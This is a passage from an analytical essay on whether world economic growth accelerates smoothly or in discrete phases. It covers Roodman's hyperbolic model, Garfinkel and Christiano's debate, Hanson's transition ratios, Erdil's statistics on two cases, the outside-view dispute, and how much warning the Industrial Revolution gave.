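When Roodman fitted the model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. A single miss of that size is unremarkable, but output was also high in 1870 and 1913, and each time it was higher in the predicted range. From 1960 onwards, its position in the range fell steadily as growth failed to accelerate.

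The model treats shocks as independent, so whether growth beats the forecast in one half-century should not affect whether it does in the next. A run of misses in the same direction suggests that something lasting changed, as proponents of separate steps claim. As with Hanson's 54 points, such a run also means that the standard error is probably too small. One participant in the online discussion of Garfinkel's work noted that a stagnant doubling is more likely to precede another stagnant one whichever view is right. The model leaves out this dependence, so it understates how widely histories could vary.

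De Long's figures, with his allowance for new goods, show the same pattern more simply. World product rose about 160-fold between 1600 and 1975, the midpoints of 1500–1700 and 1950–2000. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have risen about 16-fold, and it rose 17-fold. But a smooth hyperbola would have needed about 650 years for that 160-fold rise, while the world took 375, because growth in the industrial era was faster than on the curve.

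Growth has since fallen behind what continuous acceleration would predict. Without the allowance, world product rose about sevenfold between 1950 and 2000, which should have nearly tripled the growth rate. Instead, growth after 2000 was slightly slower than its average over the previous half-century. A steep rise followed by a plateau looks like a step. This gives little support to Hanson's preferred CES curve, though, because that curve also has growth rising through the present.

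### Garfinkel's critique

Whether the Industrial Revolution continued a trend or started one depends on how growth rates had changed before it. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Effective Altruism Forum, September 2020), Ben Garfinkel tested the claim that the growth rate had risen in proportion to the size of the economy since the beginning of farming, and found very little support for it.

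Much of Garfinkel's case is about how poor the early population figures are. But even taken at face value, they barely show acceleration. He regressed population growth on population for the years up to 1700 and got a confidence interval for the exponent of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes 0, which would mean plain exponential growth. As he added later dates, the exponent became clearly positive only around 1750. So most of the evidence for acceleration since 10,000 BC comes from the industrial revolution, which the accelerating curve is supposed to explain.

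Roodman replied that Garfinkel should have asked whether B is above 0, not whether it equals 1, because any positive value produces ever-faster growth. Garfinkel agreed, and said that mixing the two definitions had made parts of his document confusing. His interval for the data before 1700 excludes Kremer's proportional growth, but that doesn't rule out acceleration. The interval is compatible with no acceleration, and it stops only just short of Roodman's 0.55, which would mean quite a lot. Garfinkel also used ordinary error terms instead of Roodman's method.

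Paul Christiano argued that growth must have sped up during the farming era itself. If population rose fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, growth at the same rate over the previous ten thousand years would have increased it 13,000-fold, far more than any estimate of the actual increase. He granted that the population figure for AD 1 might be badly wrong. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives about a 100-fold increase over the earlier ten thousand years.

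His argument is weaker against Hanson's version, in which the farming rate applies only from about 5000 BC. Running the same two rates back over five thousand years gives rises of about 110-fold and 10-fold. At the 0.072% a year that Gurven and Davison report, population grew about 37-fold over that time, which is between the two. A constant rate throughout the farming era therefore remains possible.

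### Parameters and regional surges

Christiano also objected that three exponentials are too flexible. Hanson's preferred curve has eight adjustable parameters, while Roodman's model has four. A flexible curve can match almost any data, so it must fit much better to be equally credible. Christiano thought that, despite their flexibility, the three exponentials fit the data after 1500 terribly, and those are the only years with reasonably good figures.

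Garfinkel answered that he saw no reason why growth during a changeover should follow a sum of exponentials, especially for the whole world, where countries changed at different times. He also gave weight to evidence other than growth curves. Foragers on the move could not accumulate tools, buildings and herds as villagers could, and farming societies lacked the energy that coal later provided. These look like different economies, so it would be surprising if one equation with fixed parameters described them all.

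He listed seven such differences between farming and industrial societies, and Christiano argued that the length of the list counted against his view. If seven separate things affect growth and each changes in its own time, their combined effect should be gradual, and a jump would require them to change together. Garfinkel replied that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not anyone can explain it, and he pointed to the historian Robert Allen for one possible chain. In Allen's account, trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines made further research profitable. Christiano noticed that the growth from trade comes before the supposed tipping point in this story, and this earlier acceleration may be the more important one for a forecaster.

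Garfinkel and Christiano also read the archaeology differently. Garfinkel took the regional surges in the radiocarbon record as signs that intensive farming had raised growth in each place. Christiano observed that the dates and supposed causes differed from region to region. He had simulated smooth acceleration with random shocks, and single runs looked much like the regional records. Two exponentials can fit such a run if the analyst is free to choose where to join them. Garfinkel admitted he did not know whether archaeologists date intensive farming independently or by the population growth it is meant to explain. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon evidence is useless for this question.

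Roodman mostly sided with Christiano, but he liked the regional surges best in Garfinkel's document. He had designed his model partly to test whether the apparent episodes could be noise around a smooth trend, and he concluded that they could not. "So, sure, growth accelerations may be best seen as episodic," he wrote. This is a substantial concession, since he built the best version of the smooth curve. He also put significant weight on the possibility that the episodes are all in the past.

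Another objection is that if more people mean more ideas, China should have had the advantage over Britain, with something like thirty times its population. Yet Garfinkel reports that historians usually credit China with negligible technical progress in the period. A model that treats the world as a single economy cannot address this difference. Including random shocks does help with a related objection, that a smooth curve makes the Industrial Revolution inevitable. In roughly a quarter of the reruns of Roodman's model from 10,000 BC, growth takes off before AD 1. But because the model allows takeoff two thousand years earlier, it doesn't explain much about why the Industrial Revolution happened when it did.

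Writing on his blog Cold Takes after this debate, Holden Karnofsky still called the record "a reasonable (though ambiguous) fit" with acceleration. That seems fair for the overall slope, but even "ambiguous" overstates the evidence for the shape of the curve before 1700.

### Theories that produce steps

Roodman knew of no simple theory that produces separate steps, an objection that better data would not settle. He meant a theory whose equations use the economy's present state to determine what it does next. Hanson's formula instead calculates the economy's size from the date, and it does not explain why a new phase should begin.

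Steady growth is hard to explain too. Roodman analysed a standard family of growth equations in which people reinvest output in technology, machinery and population. If all three depend on output, constant growth almost never occurs, and the economy either explodes or decays. Textbook models grow steadily because economists assume that some input, usually technology or population, grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Long exponential phases therefore need an explanation as much as the jumps between them do. This is the best theoretical argument for continuous acceleration, although it is hard to reconcile with income per person in the United States, which has grown at close to 1.7% a year for two centuries.

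Theories with two regimes supply part of what Roodman asked for. In Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's (2002) model, the same goods can be produced by a method that needs land or by one that doesn't. At first the landless method is too unproductive to be worth using. Technology improves until the method becomes profitable, and then workers and capital move to it, where land does not limit growth. The underlying technology improves without a jump, and the change comes from people switching methods once a threshold is passed.

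Oded Galor and David Weil (2000) get a similar result by modeling family decisions. A growing population gradually speeds up invention, much as in Kremer's account. Once technology changes fast enough, schooling becomes worthwhile, and parents have fewer children and educate them more. Educated people invent faster, which raises the return to schooling again. Continuous acceleration can therefore produce an abrupt shift that resembles a change of phase.

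These theories show that steps can occur without a mysterious cause. They are weaker evidence that steps actually happened, because their designers built in one switch to reproduce the Industrial Revolution. They include no general rule for how often such switches occur or how large they are, and explaining the shift to farming would require another switch.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's work, the economic historian Anton Howes suggested that growth might occur in steps at every scale. A new machine brings large gains to its first users, smaller gains to later ones, and none once everybody has it. Frequent bursts of this kind add up to what looks like smooth exponential growth, while widely spaced ones look like stagnation. Their effect also depends on the size of the sector they reach. A brilliant improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected an economy made up mostly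 of farms.

Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) raise a different doubt, about whether growth within a phase is exponential. Under additive growth, productivity gains a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage. If it starts at 100 and gains 2 a year, growth is 2% at first but only 1% by the time productivity reaches 200. The first doubling takes 50 years and the next takes 100. Such a phase has no single doubling time, so the transition ratio would depend on which doubling time one divided by. The yearly gain could still jump between phases, but the growth rate would start to fall as soon as the jump was over. Total output need not follow the same path, because it also depends on the number of workers.

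### What each view implies about sudden change

Both views allow growth to become many times faster. If growth comes in steps, it can stay close to its old rate until the new part of the economy is large enough to affect the total, and the change may then take only a fraction of the old doubling time. Hyperbolic growth accelerates continuously, and the change takes longer.

Growth on a hyperbolic curve still speeds up abruptly at the end. In a sixtyfold rise in the growth rate, the first doubling takes about half the time, and the last tenfold increase, from six to sixty times the original rate, takes only the final 15%. If growth were already on the curve, and world product were doubling every 15 or 20 years at the start, the whole rise would take between about 20 and 50 years.

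The world economy is not clearly on the accelerating curve now. Starting from 2019 output, Roodman's preferred fit gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Ignoring shocks and depreciation, reaching infinity in 28 years with B = 0.55 would require growth of about 6.5% a year already in 2019, when it was below 4%. Roodman does not expect infinite output. He takes the result as a sign that the model omits something important, perhaps natural resources, and that the economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. When he ran a simulation in which production depletes natural resources, output accelerated and then collapsed.

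Separate steps can lead to an outcome similar to that of continuous acceleration. Hanson's next phase would double the economy in days or weeks, and Roodman points out that the phase after that could follow within days. In practice, the two views differ in how they treat the last fifty years, in which growth has not sped up. Every further doubling at a constant rate is evidence against a hyperbolic model. A step model predicts a long period of growth at a constant rate before the next step, but the same period would occur if no further step were coming.

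## What can be inferred from two cases

If growth does come in steps, and both past transitions took less time than one doubling of the phase before, then anyone forecasting the speed of a third transition has two numbers to use. Hanson's fitted curve gives a transition ratio of 0.011 for farming and 0.47 for industry.

In his 2000 paper, Hanson explicitly assumes that each new phase's speed-up, and the number of doublings it lasts, come from distributions that stay the same over time. Past values are then samples from the same distributions as future ones. He does not treat the length of transitions this way. To illustrate a future transition, he gives it the same exponent as the shift to industry.

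### Arithmetic with two ratios

Neither Hanson nor Erdil published the calculations below, which are plain arithmetic on the two ratios.

The simplest inference assumes only that the three transitions are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't make any one of them more likely than another to be slow. Each is then equally likely to have the highest ratio, so the chance that the third ratio exceeds both earlier ones is one in three, whatever the distribution. This tells us little, because the third ratio could exceed 0.47 and still be well below 1.

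Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next ratio will be below 1. After s successes in n trials, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at (s + 1)/(n + 2), so two ratios below 1 out of two give 3/4. The rule assumes at the start that every long-run success rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so it gives 1/2 before there are any cases. Another standard starting assumption, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1, gives 5/6 after the same two cases.

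A log-normal model, unlike the previous two methods, uses the sizes of the ratios. It assumes that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The natural logarithms of 0.011 and 0.47 are −4.51 and −0.76. Their mean is −2.63, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.07, and their standard deviation is 2.66. A forecast of a new case must also allow for error in the mean, which widens the spread to 2.66 × √1.5, or 3.25. With two observations, the forecast follows a t distribution with one degree of freedom, which has half of its probability within one unit of the centre. The 50% prediction interval for the logarithm is therefore −2.63 ± 3.25, which corresponds to ratios from about 0.003 to 1.9.

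The 90% interval is absurdly wide, running from about one ten-billionth to 60 million. At today's doubling time, that means anything from a twentieth of a second to a billion years. Two cases are the fewest from which anyone can estimate how much outcomes vary, as Erdil's Metaculus essay notes, but the estimate is so poor that the tails of the forecast are useless.

The answer also depends on which pair of ratios goes in.

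| Ratios for farming and industry | Where they come from | 50% interval for the third | Chance it is below 1 | Chance it is below a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 and 0.47 | Hanson's CES curve | 0.003 to 1.9 | 72% | 62% |
| 0.11 and 0.28 | A foraging phase of 200,000 years, and an industrial phase that doubles every 15 years | 0.08 to 0.39 | 86% | 63% |
| 1.4 and 0.96 | The growth rate just before each change, with the radiocarbon rate for foragers | 0.84 to 1.6 | 36% | 7% |

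The narrow intervals in the last two rows are less reliable than they look. Two draws from the same normal distribution land within half a standard deviation of each other more than a quarter of the time, so two similar ratios are weak evidence that all such ratios are similar. The choice of divisor matters more than any of the statistics, because changing it lowers the chance of a ratio below 1 from 86% to 36%.

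All of these calculations also leave out the size of the next speed-up, although both past ratios are low mainly because growth rose roughly a hundredfold. Applying the same log-normal method to Hanson's two exponents, 2.4 and 0.094, separates size from sharpness. It gives a 70% chance that the ratio is below 1 for a hundredfold speed-up, 46% for a tenfold speed-up, and 31% for a tripling. The two cases therefore support a quick third transition mainly if the speed-up is also very large.

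### How the cases got into the sample

Historians singled out the agricultural and industrial revolutions long before anyone calculated a transition ratio, because growth and ways of life changed so visibly. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson describes the past as a series of "abrupt, seemingly unheralded transitions". Historians probably would not have named a rise in growth spread over five doublings, which would look like the continuous acceleration in Roodman's model. If people only recognise transitions whose ratio is below 1, then finding two out of two below 1 is no evidence about the rest, and the estimate from Laplace's rule drops from 3/4 back to its starting value of 1/2.

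The usual count leaves out at least one candidate for a slow transition, the shift out of the unexplained 58-year phase in Hanson's four-term sum, which had a ratio of 2.2. With that case included, Laplace's rule gives 3/5. Hanson had reasons for dismissing that phase, but with so few cases, that one decision changes the result by 15 percentage points.

The two cases also leave out growth spurts that faded. Under the Song dynasty (960–1279), China's population roughly doubled and its ironworks burned coal on a large scale, but the growth did not last. The Dutch Republic became the richest country in Europe in the seventeenth century, then grew little for most of the eighteenth. Neither permanently changed the world's growth rate, so neither has a transition ratio. Leaving them out is right for estimating how long a completed shift takes, but wrong for estimating the chance that a burst of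 fast growth will turn into a new phase. Counting Song China and the Dutch Republic as failures and England as a success, Laplace's rule puts that chance at 2/5. Even this small sample is disputed, since Erdil counts the Dutch boom as part of the shift to industry.

In the 2004 essay that Finney reposted, Hanson lists fire, writing, cities, printing presses, steam engines and electricity among hundreds of major innovations that were each part of some growth phase but did not raise the growth rate by themselves. If all we know about a technology is that it is important, then, the chance that it will start a new phase is very small. Another of Hanson's papers concluded that no single technology was likely to push the economy quickly into very fast growth, and Finney asked how Hanson reconciled this with a forecast that computer technology might do so. The two positions are compatible if such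 technologies are very rare, but in that case the agricultural and industrial revolutions cannot help us recognise one.

### Whether a third transition would resemble the first two

Industry could not have come before farming. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky traces one possible chain in which farming tied people to one place, which made trade regular, and regular trade led to records of debt and then to writing. Surplus food and cities also let some people specialise. Hanson's suggestion that each new phase needs a minimum scale also implies that later phases depend on earlier ones.

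Dependence of this kind reduces the information in the two cases, but it does not by itself invalidate the calculation, because the three transitions are still exchangeable if the same influences act on all of them equally. A trend would be a more serious problem. If the ratio rose again by the same factor as it did between Hanson's two cases, the third would be about 20. With the better-supported figures of 0.11 and 0.28, the same extrapolation gives 0.7. Two cases are too few to show whether the difference between them is a trend or scatter.

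Hanson suggests that the two transitions differed in speed because farming replaced foraging, whereas industry complemented farming. Someone who accepts this explanation, and who knows whether the next technology will replace or complement the existing economy, should use only the matching case, which leaves a sample of one.

At other times Hanson has argued that the transitions were alike. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he treated this as a hypothesis and tried to test it on prehistory. He reasoned that if the shift to farming was as smooth as the shift to industry, growth should have sped up gradually from about 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900 in the shift to industry. Those dates imply ratios of 0.42 for farming and 0.33 for industry. With these ratios, the log-normal method would give a 93% chance that a third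 ratio is below 1.

He contrasted this with a popular theory that human behaviour changed suddenly around 50,000 years ago, and cited new finds against it. One study dated stone-tipped spears to 200,000 years earlier than archaeologists had thought, and excavators in Jordan had found a 20,000-year-old settlement with objects typical of much later sites. These finds are good evidence that behaviour changed gradually, but they provide little evidence about population growth. A transition of 95,000 years is also about forty times as long as the one on Hanson's fitted curve.

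### Adding older transitions

Because two cases are a small sample, Hanson looked for more in the history of life. The body mass of the largest animal has doubled about every 70 million years since the Cambrian explosion, when animals first became common in the fossil record some 550 million years ago. Brain size relative to body size doubled about every 50 million years. Together, these trends doubled the size of the largest brain every 34 million years, or about 16 times in total. The human population then grew about 150 times faster, which is in line with the later speed-ups.

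The shift from brain growth to population growth adds no evidence about speed, because Hanson's table has a question mark in place of its exponent, which leaves it without a transition ratio. Assuming a duration would not help, since even a shift lasting five million years would give a ratio of only 0.15 against a doubling time of 34 million years. Hanson also warns that brain size is not directly comparable with world product. The ratio would divide the time taken by a change in human numbers by a doubling time for brain size.

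It is also doubtful that brain growth was smooth, at least when examined closely. *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) combined fourteen studies of fossil skulls from the line leading to modern humans and found four successive phases of stasis and change. Hanson's figures track the largest brain of any animal over half a billion years, so stops and starts in one lineage do not contradict them. But Hanson wrote in a 2004 essay that human brains tripled after our ancestors appeared two million years ago. That is one doubling every 1.3 million years, far faster than the trend that is supposed to describe the period before people, and it occurred right where the two phases meet.

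Erdil thinks the Cambrian explosion and the origin of life, about four billion years ago, were also sudden. He left them out of his essay because so little is known about what happened and when. The transition ratio can't be calculated for either one, because nobody has a doubling time for whatever came before. Hanson's essay goes back further, to the expansion of the universe, in which the distance between galaxies will double about every ten billion years. The universe has barely completed one doubling, and it is hard to see why the distance between galaxies would be evidence about economies.

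The rise of cities has a better claim to count as a transition, since it is at least part of economic history. Hanson's paper cites work by Marvin Goodfriend and John McDermott, who modelled it as a change from one exponential growth rate to another. However, cities arose within the farming phase, and the world series has no separate jump in growth at that point. Counting their rise as a transition would mean splitting the farming phase in two on grounds other than measured growth, and the new ratio would depend on where the split was made.

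Erdil used an analogy from physics to show what can go wrong with such a list. As aluminium vapour cools, it condenses into a liquid, then freezes, and close to absolute zero it becomes a superconductor. Physicists call all three changes phase transitions, but the first two change the metal's density, while the third changes how it conducts electricity. Someone who had seen only condensation and freezing would have little idea what to expect from the third.

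### Erdil's calculation of when a phase ends

Erdil used the two cases to estimate how long the industrial phase will last. His calculation is a good example of what can be inferred from two observations, but it covers only when transitions happen, not how long they take. The result would be the same whether both past transitions had taken one year or ten thousand.

He took the number of doublings in each completed phase from Hanson's paper, 8.9 for foraging and 7.5 for farming, and assumed that industry had already lasted 10. In the version he prefers, a phase has the same chance of ending in every doubling, so the number of doublings follows an exponential distribution. The unknown is the rate at which phases end. He started with a conventional "uninformative" prior, proportional to one over the rate, and updated it on the data. The data amount to two endings in 16.4 doublings, plus 10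 doublings of industry without one. Working this through, the chance that the phase ends within the next x doublings is

1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + x))²

For two doublings this gives 14%, the figure Erdil reports from his simulation.

His other version uses a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail. Under a Pareto distribution, the longer a phase has already lasted, the longer it will probably continue. He applied it to the number of doublings plus one, and the formula becomes

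1 − (6.83 / (6.83 + ln((11 + x)/11)))²

The table compares the two. Apart from the 14%, the figures come from these formulas and not from Erdil's essay.

| | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Phase ends within 2 doublings | 14% | 5% |
| Within 5 doublings | 29% | 10% |
| Within 10 doublings | 47% | 17% |
| Median | 11 doublings | 175 doublings |

With a doubling time of 20 years, the medians are about 220 years and 3,500 years. Erdil rejects the Pareto version because it implies more growth than is physically believable. After 175 more doublings, or 3,500 years, world product would be about 5 × 10^52 times its present size. That reason seems sound, but it comes from physics, not from the two cases.

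The two cases count slightly against both versions, because the foraging and farming phases lasted a similar number of doublings, 8.9 and 7.5. If phases ended at random with a constant chance per doubling, two of them would match this closely only about one time in twelve. Under the Pareto version, they would do so about one time in thirty. Hanson mentions a theory that would make phases more alike, in which a larger economy has proportionally more chances to discover the next way of growing. Most of those chances come in the last few doublings, so phases would tend to end at a similar scale. But the 8.9 figure depends on an uncertain start date for foraging, so the match may be a coincidence.

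Erdil's result also depends on his choice of prior. If every rate is equally likely beforehand, the exponential version's median drops from 11 doublings to 7. His essay gives a simpler estimate, a 10% chance per doubling, which happens to produce a median of 7 as well. Adding Hanson's 16 doublings of brain growth as a third completed phase does not change the original median of 11.

Erdil concludes that people who expect a transition within two doublings need strong evidence. To raise the probability from 14% to 50%, the present state of the world would have to be about six times as likely if the phase were about to end as if it weren't. The Pareto version would require a factor of about twenty.

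Hanson drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same two phases. In his preferred model, an industrial phase with as many doublings of world product as foraging or farming would have ended in 1976 or 1996. Counting only the doublings of the new part of the economy moves those dates to 2067 and 2075. In his 2004 essay, he expected a new phase within about seven more doublings, roughly the number that would remain if industry lasted 16 doublings, as brain growth did. Under Erdil's exponential model, the chance of a new phase within that many doublings is 38%.

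### Brian Holtz's objection

Brian Holtz, in *All of Brian Holtz's Comments + Replies*, a page on the forum LessWrong, objected that Erdil was pointing to "just two particular transitions in all of human history". He suspected that the argument relied heavily on the word "phase", which suggests a single underlying process that passes through stages. Nobody would expect a formula to link three "epochs" or "periods". He accepted that a third change might matter as much as the other two, but that would not make the three changes instances of a law. Holtz added that people called it naive when the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from technology trends, even though each trend had dozens of data points.

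Erdil replied that every forecast needs some model, and that assuming growth will continue at its present rate is also a model, one that has failed badly over thousands of years. He thought Kurzweil's trends were less relevant, despite the larger amount of data behind them, because progress in a particular technology need not transform the economy. He conceded that his essay did not contain enough evidence to justify the word "phase", which he used because of more detailed history, such as the slow growth of China and India for most of the past. He agreed that Holtz was right to be sceptical of so little evidence.

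This reply answers part of the objection. Holtz had no better forecast to offer, and two changes of growth rate are enough to show that growth rates can change. But Erdil's calculation also assumes that the next transition is drawn from the same distribution as the other two, which Holtz doubted. Forecasters have to use some model, but that is no reason to trust this one's numbers.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the outside view

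Taking an outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, while taking an inside view means reasoning from the details of the case at hand. Psychologists have found that outside views work better for tasks such as writing a textbook, where people's own plans are usually too optimistic. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for years about whether to extend the outside view to the history of growth, which Hanson favored and Yudkowsky opposed.

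*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson 2005) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Yudkowsky said that an outside view needs cases that are close to independent and drawn from the same distribution. He argued that it works when forecasters can look up what happened the last dozen times people tried much the same thing. If they have to invent the reference class after framing the question, the answer they expect will influence which cases they pick. Hanson replied that statistics can be done on any dataset, and that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement. He conceded that dropping cases because of how they would affect the result could introduce bias.

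Yudkowsky presents his argument as a dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain*. Plato argues that because sleepers wake, the dead return to life, since both are cycles. His opponent asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns out and stays out. He adds that giving several unlike things one name does not make them random samples from one barrel. A commenter on the dialogue compared Hanson's growth argument to predicting the next Miss World's shoe size from those of the last four.

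When two people choose different reference classes, the outside view gives them no way to settle their disagreement. Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, calls this "reference class tennis". One writer had dismissed forecasts of a technological singularity by grouping them with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had never come true. Hanson grouped the singularity with past jumps in growth and reached a very different forecast. In a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, Hanson said that inside and outside views lie on a continuum, and that what matters is how well grounded the concepts are. He added that he had done much more than project from earlier jumps. His 2004 essay supports this, since it also argues that because about 70% of world income pays for human labour, machines that replaced it could have an enormous effect, whereas cheaper land or energy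 could not.

Yudkowsky instead asked what had caused the pattern and whether those causes would still operate. A trend in computer chips that depends on human engineers may not survive the arrival of engineers that think a million times faster. His best example is the first nuclear reactor, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Enrico Fermi built it up in layers of uranium and graphite, and calculated that the chain reaction would become self-sustaining between layers 56 and 57. An onlooker could not have predicted this from the behaviour of the first 56 layers. Fermi could calculate the threshold because he had a theory and could measure the relevant quantity. As a commenter pointed out, Yudkowsky had no comparable model. In a 2004 essay, Hanson admits that economists are "still pretty ignorant" about what caused the earlier transitions, which makes it hard to say whether those causes still apply.

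Hanson and Yudkowsky continued the argument in 2008, in an exchange they later published as a book. That November, Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if his series of growth phases failed to continue. Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half, which is less confident than much of his writing on the subject. His answer implies a chance of between 1/2 and 3/4 that the series continues, and Laplace's rule gives the top of that range, 3/4, for a third success after two.

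## How much warning earlier transitions gave

A short transition could still give plenty of warning if people spotted the new kind of economy while it was too small to affect world growth. If they found out only when total growth picked up, the transition would already have begun. Erdil expects little warning, while Hanson's account of how new phases begin implies rather more.

### Less than half a doubling time

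In his Metaculus essay, Erdil judges from the two past transitions that signs of a new one appear less than half a doubling time ahead. The world economy now doubles about every 20 years, so that would give less than a decade of warning. He concludes that the lack of anything unusual today should not change anyone's estimate of the odds of a transition over the next century. He also doubts that people could have guessed what the next phase would be based on. In 1400, industry was not growing much faster than anything else.

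Erdil doesn't explain where the half comes from or what would count as a sign, but one can test the rule on things that later mattered, such as coal. Wrigley's energy figures, published by VoxEU, imply that coal use in England and Wales doubled in about 36 years between the 1560s and the 1600s, when English output took more than a century to double. If world growth finished speeding up in 1950, this rise in coal use began about 385 years earlier, or 0.42 of a farming-era doubling. The year 1400 falls outside the half-doubling limit, as Erdil's remark about industry requires.

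The rule fits less well within England. About 215 years passed between the 1560s and the break in total output in 1781, which is 0.65 of a doubling even at the slow peak-to-peak rate. We also look at coal only because we know what happened later.

### The new economy inside the old one

If a new sector grows at its own pace inside the old economy, as Hanson suggested, it would give longer warning. His example was scientific journals, which doubled in number about every 15 years from 1750. World product did not double that quickly until after 1950, so someone counting journals in 1800 could, in principle, have seen the later growth rate 150 years early.

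In practice, nobody had a reason to count journals instead of ships or sheep. Someone who counted journals in 1750 would also have got the rate wrong, because the number of journals had grown more slowly until then.

On Hanson's preferred curve for industry, the new part of the economy is also far too small for any statistician to find when world growth speeds up. It is much easier to find with the plain sum, where it must be about a tenth of the economy by the time growth has risen a tenth of the way to its new rate.

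### What people in Britain saw and missed

Adam Smith published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776. Kennedy (2005), in *What Industrial Revolution?*, finds no sign that Smith or his contemporaries knew that commerce was turning into something new. James Watt, who later transformed the steam engine, worked in Glasgow University's instrument workshop from 1756 to 1765, and Smith taught at the university for most of those years.

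Smith had good reasons for expecting growth to end, which Wrigley (2003) sets out in *The Quest for the Industrial Revolution*. Land supplied food, nearly all raw materials and the charcoal for smelting metals. A growing economy therefore had to use worse land or work its existing land harder, and either way returns fell. Smith looked for evidence in interest rates. The English government could borrow at 3% in peacetime and the Dutch at 2%, which suggested to him that Holland was running out of profitable investments. He thought Holland was close to having its "full complement of riches" and that England was not far behind.

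England in 1800 looked much like the Netherlands a century or so earlier. About 40% of Dutch workers were in farming in the 1670s, as were about 40% of English male workers in 1800. In 1700, 34% of the Dutch lived in towns of 5,000 or more, compared with 27.5% of the English a century later. The Dutch economy stalled after reaching this point. A forecaster in 1800 who relied on precedent would probably have chosen the Netherlands as the closest case and predicted that England would stall too.

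Wrigley argues that growth didn't stall as Smith expected because coal freed England from dependence on its land. The Dutch had burned peat, which stores thousands of years of plant growth, whereas coal seams store millions. Smith's argument was sound for an economy that ran on plants, but he couldn't have known how far England would move away from relying on them.

The economists who followed him were no more hopeful. Thomas Malthus published his essay on population in 1798, just as its warning was ceasing to apply to his own country. David Ricardo wrote in 1817 that the laws of nature would make the limits of the land permanent. According to *The classical economists* (2016), all three men saw no reason why most people should be better off after an expansion than before it. In the mid-nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill was still worrying about the supply of land.

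Other people did notice the change. The economic historian Mokyr, in *The New Economic History and the Industrial Revolution*, calls the idea that contemporaries were unaware of it "simply and patently false" and cites three examples. In 1814 the merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun wrote that nobody could contemplate the last thirty years of British manufacturing "without wonder and astonishment". A year later the mill owner Robert Owen credited the cotton machines with a rapid increase in the country's wealth and population. Even Ricardo added a chapter on machinery to the third edition of his *Principles*.

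Riello and O'Brien (2004), in *Reconstructing the Industrial Revolution*, are more doubtful. They grant that Colquhoun and Owen had some sense of a break with the past, but find little evidence that many educated Britons saw a change that mattered beyond Britain. Industry was concentrated in a few districts, while most of the governing class lived in the countryside and spent the season in London or Bath. Foreign visitors often saw more, and French, Belgian and German writers were using the phrase "industrial revolution" long before it caught on in English.

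This disagreement is smaller than it seems, because hardly anyone who saw the machines knew that the growth would continue. Mokyr himself thinks it was impossible to tell in 1815 whether the progress was temporary.

Colquhoun was writing some thirty years after growth in Britain's total output had roughly tripled, so his account came too late to warn Britain. It was still early for the world as a whole, where growth kept rising for more than a century.

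### Whether better statistics would have helped

Nobody in 1800 had figures for national output. Riello and O'Brien report that before the first census, in 1801, a significant minority of educated people thought the population was stagnant or shrinking. A modern government would not make that mistake, which is a reason to expect more warning of the next transition.

But accurate figures could have misled people too. Mokyr sets out Crafts's revised estimates of British growth.

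| Period | Income per person | Industrial output |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1760 | 0.3% a year | 0.62% a year |
| 1760–1800 | 0.17% | 1.96% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.52% | 3.0% |

A statistician with these numbers in 1800 would have found income per person growing more slowly than before the cotton mills. Industrial output gave a much clearer signal, and patents gave an earlier one, turning sharply upward in the late 1750s, about 25 years before total output sped up. Patents would have been a useful indicator for anyone who knew to watch them, though they count inventions of every quality, and faster growth need not follow a burst of them.

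### Why fast sectors usually slow down

Cotton was the obvious fast-growing sector of the time. The table gives figures for British cotton exports from Spartacus Educational's *Cotton Industry*.

| Years | Value of cotton exports | Share of all exports |
|---|---|---|
| 1784–86 | £0.8 million | 6% |
| 1794–96 | £3.4 million | 16% |
| 1804–06 | £15.9 million | 42% |
| 1814–16 | £18.7 million | 42% |
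| 1834–36 | £22.4 million | 48% |
| 1854–56 | £34.9 million | 34% |

Cotton exports doubled every 4.6 years for twenty years, then only a little more than doubled over the next fifty. If they had kept growing at the early pace, they would have reached about £1.5 billion a year by 1834–36, more than thirty times Britain's actual total exports.

Falling prices explain part of the slowdown, because the value of exports rose less than the quantity. But growth in the quantity slowed as well. On Mokyr's figures, Britain's use of raw cotton grew by 10.8% a year from 1780 to 1800 and by 5.4% a year from 1800 to 1840.

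A sector cannot grow faster than the economy forever, since it cannot become larger than the whole. It usually slows long before that, because customers who already have plenty of a product buy more only if it gets cheaper, and because the sector has to draw workers and materials from parts of the economy that grow slowly. By 1801, cotton already employed 36% of Lancashire's working population, so the mills could not have doubled their workforce many more times without bringing in people from elsewhere.

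Hanson says in his 2000 paper that processes that grow much faster than the economy are common, and that almost all of them slow down as the size of the economy limits them. Very rarely, one changes the economy so deeply that total growth speeds up to match. Fast growth in one such process is therefore weak evidence that a new phase is coming, and so is the importance of an invention.

Likewise, a slowdown in one industry is weak evidence against a transition. Cotton was part of a transition, yet its growth rate halved after 1800, while growth in total British output held up because other industries were expanding. Growth in coal use slowed after 1700, and an observer in 1750 might reasonably have concluded that its fastest growth was over, but coal use then grew twelvefold in a century.

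### When a small sector starts to move the total

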